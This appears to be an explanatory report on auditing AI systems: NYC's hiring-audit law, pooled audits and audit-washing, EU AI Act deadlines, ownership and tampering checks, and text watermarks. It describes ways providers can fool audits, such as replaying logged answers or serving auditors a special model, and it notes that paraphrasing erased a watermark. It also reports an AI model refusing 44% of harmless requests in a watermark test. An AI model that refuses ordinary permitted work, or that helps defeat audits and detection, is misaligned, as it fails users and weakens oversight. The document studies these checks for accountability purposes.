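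Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The department's first example includes 250 such applicants. If all of them were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If it had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

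An auditor can't fill in missing race data by guessing from people's names, because the city forbids inferred data. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data, as 16% of the reports did. The city sets no standard for test data. Some auditors gave fictitious applicants random scores, which doesn't show how the hiring tool treats anyone. Other test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

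None of these studies measured whether the law made employers hire more fairly. The law's clearest achievement so far is the published material, which let outsiders find these faults but is often incomplete. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires. In 62%, they couldn't find the job the tool was for, though the law doesn't require that information.

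### Who checked the employers?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office reviews the work of public agencies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also found that the department hadn't followed its own procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

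The department relied mainly on complaints, and in 2024 it said it had received none. One possible reason is that 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also rarely know that software has rejected them, so even a perfect helpline might receive few calls.

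The 17 potential breaches don't show how common violations are. Nobody had fully investigated them, and all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, which excluded any employer that ignored the law completely.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day are therefore a weak deterrent for an employer that posts nothing and attracts no complaint.

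That policy may change. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The department will have to divide its attention between hiring audits and its work on pricing, subscriptions and chatbots. Separately, New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

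### How can a pooled audit hide a gap?

Several employers that use the same tool can combine their data in one audit, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. The city lets an employer rely on a pooled audit if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Gerchick and colleagues found many identical figures in audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue. They couldn't establish why, but pooling is a plausible explanation.

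Combining results in this way can make a gap disappear. In this invented example, one tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 120 of 300 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs pooled | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

Group B does worse in both jobs, but the pooled ratio shows no gap because most of group B applied for the job that is easier to get. Gaps can also cancel out if the tool favours one group for the first job and the other group for the second. Pooling can also hide a serious gap at a small employer when most of the data comes from a large employer with equal rates.

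*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in real data. It analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, using records from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and pymetrics' models then recommend some of them. Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Every other racial group also had a ratio above 0.8.

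The researchers then looked separately at each job with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a job as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. About 82 of the 772 jobs with enough data (10.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These jobs were relatively popular and received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian candidates, the figures were 5.3% of jobs and 15% of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian candidates for those jobs at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward.

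pymetrics had tried to remove such gaps from every model before using it. One possible reason they reappeared is that a model balanced on one set of people can still treat groups differently among those who actually apply.

The study shows what pooling can hide, but its data ends in December 2022, before New York began enforcing its law, so it does not show how often this has happened in the city's audits. It covers one vendor with an unusual method, and only about 40% of applicants stated their race. Adverse impact is not automatically illegal, since an employer may be able to justify its selection method. Dunham's trade-press article *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) goes too far in saying that the system "discriminated" in these jobs.

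Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each job separately, as in American employment guidelines. However, a single job may have too few applicants for a precise result, and testing hundreds of jobs produces some false alarms. The researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 jobs before correcting for the number of tests, and in 82 afterward. An auditor could reasonably publish the pooled result alongside results for every job with enough data.

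Group ratios don't show some harms, such as the same person being passed over for every job. Among people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would explain. An employer that audits only its own jobs can't see this, because it doesn't know what happened to its applicants elsewhere.

An employer that relies on a vendor's pooled audit also takes a legal risk. The city holds the employer, not the vendor, responsible for having an audit, and Sarah Bana told Dunham that the hiring firm bears the legal risk. Vendors may be exposed too. In a case against the software company Workday, a federal judge has ruled that a vendor can count as an employer under anti-discrimination law if it screens applicants for its clients.

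### Who pays the auditor and picks the data?

The city's rules bar auditors with a financial stake in the vendor, but the employer or the vendor still chooses and hires the auditor. An auditor known for harsh reports could therefore lose clients to a more lenient rival. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One auditor stated in its reports whether a tool had "passed", even when data was missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no report in which that auditor had failed a tool.

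The client also supplies the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law lets companies leave out some periods as long as they disclose it. Suppose a tool's true ratio is 0.80 and each quarter's figure has an even chance of being higher. A company that could choose the best of four quarters would have one above 0.80 about 94% of the time. A reader who knew that the audit covered only one quarter still wouldn't know the ratios for the other three.

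The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that falsely assure people that a company is following norms and laws. It cites a privacy assessment that suggested Google had complied perfectly, although courts had ruled against the company during the same period. It also describes the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. The auditors were independent enough to publish severe criticism, but nothing obliged Facebook to act on it, and the company said it would not make every change they wanted.

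Auditors accept much of this criticism but blame the rules. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the audit firm Eticas describe the city's tests as a minimum and discuss problems with the metrics and the reliability of the data. They want other cities and states to write better laws rather than give up on audits. In earlier interviews that Gerchick and colleagues summarise, audit providers said they had trouble getting the data they needed and feared that vague rules would let bad actors select favourable data.

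This is a good answer to some of the criticisms, because an auditor can't supply race data that is missing for half the applicants or make an employer stop using a tool. It is a poor defence of using random test scores or the word "passed". The city sets only minimum requirements and expressly allows auditors to explain the data and calculations further, so an auditor could have stated what the figures left out.

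Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term "bias laundering" for audits that begin after an institution has chosen what its system should predict, as with the hospital algorithm that predicted costs. Such an audit may lend authority to a bad policy even if it is technically sound, so a better auditor would not solve the problem. They propose that auditors also ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and whether the people affected can contest a decision.

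### California and the European Union

California may take on a role in overseeing auditors. Belsky's *California creates independent AI auditors* reported in October 2026 that two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, were central to a move towards independent oversight of AI in workplaces. The report is weak evidence that either is in force, because its summary mentions only bills, although its headline implies that the change has already happened.

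The EU's AI Act relies less on hired auditors. Providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring and credit-scoring software, must manage risks, examine their training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the providers of most systems on its list of high-risk uses assess their own compliance. Only the biometric systems on the list, such as face recognition, may need assessment by an outside body. A lender could therefore certify its own credit model, although regulators would have the inspection powers described earlier.

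Some organisations must also assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they start using it. They have to identify the groups affected, assess the risks and plan how to deal with complaints. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the Act encourages organisations to involve those groups "where appropriate" but doesn't require it in every case.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying those for hiring, credit and the other listed uses until December 2027 at the latest. In August 2026, Ragnedda and Ruiu wrote that a political agreement had postponed the requirements while standards and guidance were being completed. The European standards bodies have been working on a standard for managing bias. Such a standard matters especially when providers assess their own systems, because without an agreed measure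 a provider could report only the measures on which its system does well.

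## What does each kind of check prove, and can they be combined?

Fairness audits, ownership checks and tampering checks all work by sending inputs to a system and studying the answers, but each establishes something different. For example, a lender could pass a fairness audit and leave its model unchanged afterwards, even though it stole the model. An output watermark is a statistical signal that an AI provider places in generated text or images so that software can later recognise them. Checking for one doesn't involve querying the system, because the checker examines content that already exists.

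In this table, a positive result means that the check found what it was looking for.

| | Fairness audit | Ownership check | Tampering check | Output watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the system treat groups alike? | Does this model derive from the owner's? | Does the system still answer as it did on a recorded date? | Did a particular AI help to produce this content? |
| Who holds the reference | The auditor, as a measure and a tolerance | The owner, as secret inputs and answers | The checker, as stored answers | The AI's provider, as a secret key |
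| Who may cheat | The provider, by giving the auditor special answers | A thief who alters the copy, or an accuser who picks misleading inputs | The provider, by recognising the check | A user who rewrites the text, or a forger who imitates the mark |
| Costliest error | Clearing a system that discriminates | Accusing an innocent company | Missing a change that harms people | Accusing someone of passing off AI text as their own |
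| What a positive result shows | The gap exceeds the tolerance on the audited inputs | The two models are probably related | The system has changed | The AI was probably involved at some point |

The row on errors is a judgement, and the parties would dispute some of it. An owner who has lost a valuable model may fear a missed copy more than a false accusation. The judgement is clearest for tampering checks, because a false alarm usually leads to one unnecessary re-audit, while a missed change can affect every later applicant.

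### An ownership check as a predicate audit

Le Merrer and colleagues write the ownership check as a predicate, like the rule for sorting flights by price. If g is the owner's model, f is the suspect's and K is the owner's secret set of inputs, the rule is

f(x) = g(x) for every x in K

A fairness auditor wants test applications that resemble real ones, while the model's owner wants test applications that an unrelated model would answer differently.

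The results also have opposite meanings. On the flight site, one list in the wrong order proves a breach, whereas in an ownership check the owner suspects a breach when the rule *holds*. In practice the owner tolerates some mismatches, because a thief may have altered the copy.

Whether a lender's model was stolen matters to the model's owner but not to the applicants it is used to assess. A model can treat applicants fairly or unfairly whether it was stolen or built by the lender. If the owner wins in court, the lender may replace the model with one that nobody has audited.

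Ownership can matter to an auditor when a lender buys its model from a vendor that has already had it audited. An ownership test could confirm that the lender's model derives from the vendor's. But it would probably give the same result even if the lender had fine-tuned the model after buying it, so a match doesn't justify relying on the vendor's audit.

### One change, three different results

An ownership watermark should survive anything a thief does to the model, whereas a tampering check should detect even the slightest change. Le Merrer and Trédan treat any change to the weights that the model's creator or operator didn't make as an attack, and adding an ownership watermark was one of the five changes they tried to detect. An owner who wants both protections should therefore add the watermark first, then have the model audited, then record the reference answers for the tampering check.

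A fairness auditor needs something in between, because a change matters to applicants only if it alters how the lender treats them. The lender in an earlier example approved 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, a gap of 0.05, and passed the audit because the tolerance was 0.10. Suppose the lender had bought its model from a firm that planted 100 random "approve" or "refuse" answers in it. After the audit, it fine-tunes the model on last year's repayments.

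In this invented case, the model still gives 88 of the 100 planted answers. An unrelated model would match about 50 by guessing, and its chance of matching at least 88 is less than one in a trillion, so the firm can still recognise its model. The tampering check raises an alarm because four of ten borderline applications now get a different answer. The old audit describes a model that the lender no longer uses. The new gap could be 0.02 or 0.15, and neither the planted answers nor the tampering check helps to determine which.

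Other changes produce other combinations:

| What the lender does | Ownership test | Tampering check | Effect on applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the weights at lower precision | Still matches | May raise an alarm | Usually very small |
| Fine-tunes the model on new loans | Still matches | Raises an alarm | Unknown without a new audit |
| Refuses everyone from one postcode before the model sees the form | Still matches | No alarm unless a stored form has that postcode | Severe for people who live there |
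| Switches to an unrelated model with the same parity gap | No longer matches | Raises an alarm | Same gap, but different people refused |

The postcode rule is the most worrying case, because it does obvious harm and both technical tests can miss it.

### Combining the checks

An auditor can get more from recorded answers by storing two kinds of application. Borderline ones show whether the model has changed. Ordinary ones, drawn at random from real applicants, show how much the change matters. A combined procedure could work like this:

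1. **Audit.** The lender commits to its model. The auditor submits randomly chosen applications, through the public website if possible, and measures the gap.
2. **Record.** On the same day, the auditor stores the answers to ten borderline applications and to 150 ordinary ones from each group, and keeps all of them secret.
3. **Surprise checks.** At unannounced times, the auditor resubmits the stored applications. If any answers differ, the auditor asks the lender what it has changed.
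4. **Re-audit.** The auditor measures the gap again on new applicants if the stored answers suggest that it may have moved too far, and otherwise on a fixed schedule.

The ordinary applications can put a limit on how far the gap has moved. Suppose a change to the model altered a share a of the decisions in one group and b in the other. Neither group's approval rate can have moved by more than the share of its decisions that changed, so the gap can't have moved by more than a + b. The chance that n random applications from each group all keep their old answers is

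(1 − a)ⁿ × (1 − b)ⁿ ≤ e^(−n(a + b))

This probability falls below 5% once a + b exceeds 3/n. If all 150 applications from each group get the same answers as before, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the gap has moved by no more than 2 percentage points. Measuring a gap from scratch to within 2 points takes thousands of applicants per group. Resubmission needs far fewer because the differences between applicants cancel out, as in a matched-pair test.

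Suppose instead that 12 of the 300 answers differ after the fine-tuning. Five men gain approval and one loses it, while five women lose approval and one gains it. The gap has grown by 8/150, or about 0.05, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.10. Added to the original 0.05, this gives a gap between about 0.06 and 0.15. That range includes the tolerance of 0.10, so the auditor has good reason to run a full re-audit.

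### Where the procedure fails

A lender that keeps a log of every application can look up any form it has seen before and return the old answer. Keeping the audit set secret doesn't prevent this, because the lender doesn't need to know which forms are the auditor's. The auditor could change details that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's name, but then an honest lender might also change its answer on a borderline form. Using new applications solves the problem but requires the much larger samples that resubmission was meant to avoid.

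The reference answers can also be wrong from the start. If the auditor uses a special interface and the lender keeps an approved model there while using a different one for customers, every later check through that interface will match the reference answers. Avoiding this is the main reason to use the public website. However, each surprise check then sends more invented applications through the website, and a French judge might weigh their number, among other things, against the auditor.

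Even an honest lender with an unchanged model can drift out of tolerance, because its applicants change. For example, if the share of low earners in group B grows, the group's approval rate falls. The model still gives every stored application the same answer as before, so only a re-audit on current applicants would reveal the new gap.

If a lender retrains its model every week, its answers to borderline applications will keep changing, and the auditor will learn nothing from the alarm that the lender hasn't already announced. The auditor should then ignore the borderline applications and rely on the ordinary ones. However, 300 random applications would usually miss a rule aimed at a few people, like the postcode rule.

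### What an output watermark reveals

Some lenders also use language models to write letters to customers, and those letters may carry an output watermark. Claude, Anthropic's language model, has one based on SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would do equally well. The model normally uses a random number to choose between such words. With the watermark, it uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead, which leaves a pattern that a detector with the same key can find.

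Desyatirikov (2026) describes the mechanism in *Watermark Claims Under Test*. The key and the preceding words give each candidate word a score of 0 or 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. In the simplest version, the model draws two candidates in the usual way and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. The detector recalculates the scores and averages them over the text. Text without the watermark averages about 0.5.

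The strength of the signal depends on how much choice the model had. If it is evenly split between two words, it draws two different words half the time, and the winner then scores 1 in three cases out of four. The average is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625

If the model gives one word a 95% probability, the average is only about 0.524. Over 200 words, chance typically moves the average by about 0.035, so a detector would usually pick up the first signal but miss this one. Deployed versions can strengthen the signal by using several keys and more rounds, but no version can mark a word when the model had no alternative.

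In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested watermark detection with the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. They set the detector to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts by mistake. It recognised 39% of 200-token watermarked prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On code it did little better than chance. The watermark affected prose quality no more than a different random seed did. Claude's detector may do better or worse, since Anthropic hasn't disclosed its settings.

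Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of about 400 tokens, 500 of them written by a watermarked model. With a 59% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, the detector would flag 295 of those 500 essays and 95 of the 9,500 that students wrote themselves. About a quarter of the accused students would be innocent.

A correct detection can mislead too. Anthropic says the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A missing mark proves even less, because the passage may be too short or the writer may have used another company's AI. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) reports a small test in which SynthID-Text was detectable in four of five original texts but in none of ten paraphrases and summaries. Marks in images and video survived 19 of 20 routine edits.

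None of this helps a refused loan applicant. A watermark in the refusal letter is evidence that a marked model wrote it, but doesn't show whether a credit model or a loan officer made the decision, or whether someone from another group would have been approved. The credit model's own one-word output, "refuse", is too short to carry a watermark.

### The duty to mark AI content

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) exclude systems that only select or rank existing content, as well as very short outputs such as single words. The duty therefore doesn't apply to a lender's "approve" or "refuse", or to a flight site's ranking, but it could apply to a generated refusal letter.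 Under the guidelines, a provider who marks content without offering any means of detection has not complied.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The law that set the December deadline also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 (Council of the European Union, 2026). The provider of an AI that writes loan refusal letters must therefore mark its output at least a year before the provider of the AI that refuses the loans must examine its training data for bias.

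High-risk systems on the market by December 2027 are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A tampering check could help show that a lender had changed its model after the deadline, but whether the change was significant would still be a legal question.

The Act requires marks to be robust "as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, but sets no figure. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) point out in *Watermarking* that no text watermark can withstand every attacker who keeps adapting their edits. They propose a certificate before release, signed reports from the detector and recalibration afterwards, which resembles auditing a lender, recording the results and auditing it again.

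Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some other organisations can apply to use its detector, which is still in private preview. Anthropic also says that the mark can't identify a user, but Nemecek and colleagues explain why nobody outside the company can confirm this. If a provider gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text to a customer by finding which key matched, and no external test could distinguish that arrangement from a single shared key. Only an audit of how the company manages its keys could confirm the claim, and no accredited body exists to carry one out.

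### An outside test of Claude's watermark

Desyatirikov's paper, from November 2026, describes a test for whether someone without the key can at least tell that a model is marked. The key and the preceding words determine which candidate word the watermark favours. The auditor therefore asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I ate 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. If the model is marked, its choice of fruit should shift with the number, and in the same direction whatever the opening words are. The test combines ten openings with nine numbers and repeats each combination many times.

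Ten early versions of the test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Experiments on a small open model showed one way the test could miss a watermark. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the same preceding words have occurred before. If the software also counts occurrences in the user's prompt, a model that copies the number from the prompt will leave the next word unmarked, which is the word the test checks. Desyatirikov doesn't claim that Claude works this way.

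In the final version, Desyatirikov therefore showed the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to write the number without the spaces. The nine numbers used differed only in their last digit. Two older models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, served as controls because Anthropic didn't yet list them as marked. Desyatirikov decided in advance that the pattern would count as a detection only if it was statistically significant on Fable and absent on Haiku, and if Fable's refusals were not concentrated on particular numbers.

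The share of answers naming the model's favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points across final digits on Fable, compared with 7 on Haiku and 12 on Sonnet. The main statistical test was significant only for Fable. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and in the first round its refusals per final digit ranged from 78 to 177. A filter that blocked some answers more often for some digits could have produced this pattern, so the result was inconclusive under the rule.

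On 8 November, after Anthropic had listed both controls as marked, Desyatirikov sent the controls the same prompts again. Sonnet 5's variation had risen from 12 to 47 points, and its pattern across the digits closely matched Fable's, although Sonnet 5 refused nothing. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation for Fable's result too. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence than the original comparison between models, because an open model with no watermark varied by 59 points in the same kind of test.

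Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no shift. Anthropic warns that this model may not carry the mark reliably if the user changes certain sampling settings, but the audit used the defaults, so that doesn't explain the result. Only Anthropic's detector could show whether the answers were marked, and Desyatirikov didn't have access to it.

The comparison of Sonnet 5 with an earlier version of itself was in effect a tampering check, and it detected a change that the law required. Likewise, an auditor who recorded a language model's judgements of CVs in July 2026 could get an alarm in December simply because the provider had added a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues note that a fixed watermark key also makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. Ten answers about one CV may then contain less information than ten independent ones, and an auditor who treats them as independent will overstate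 the result's precision.
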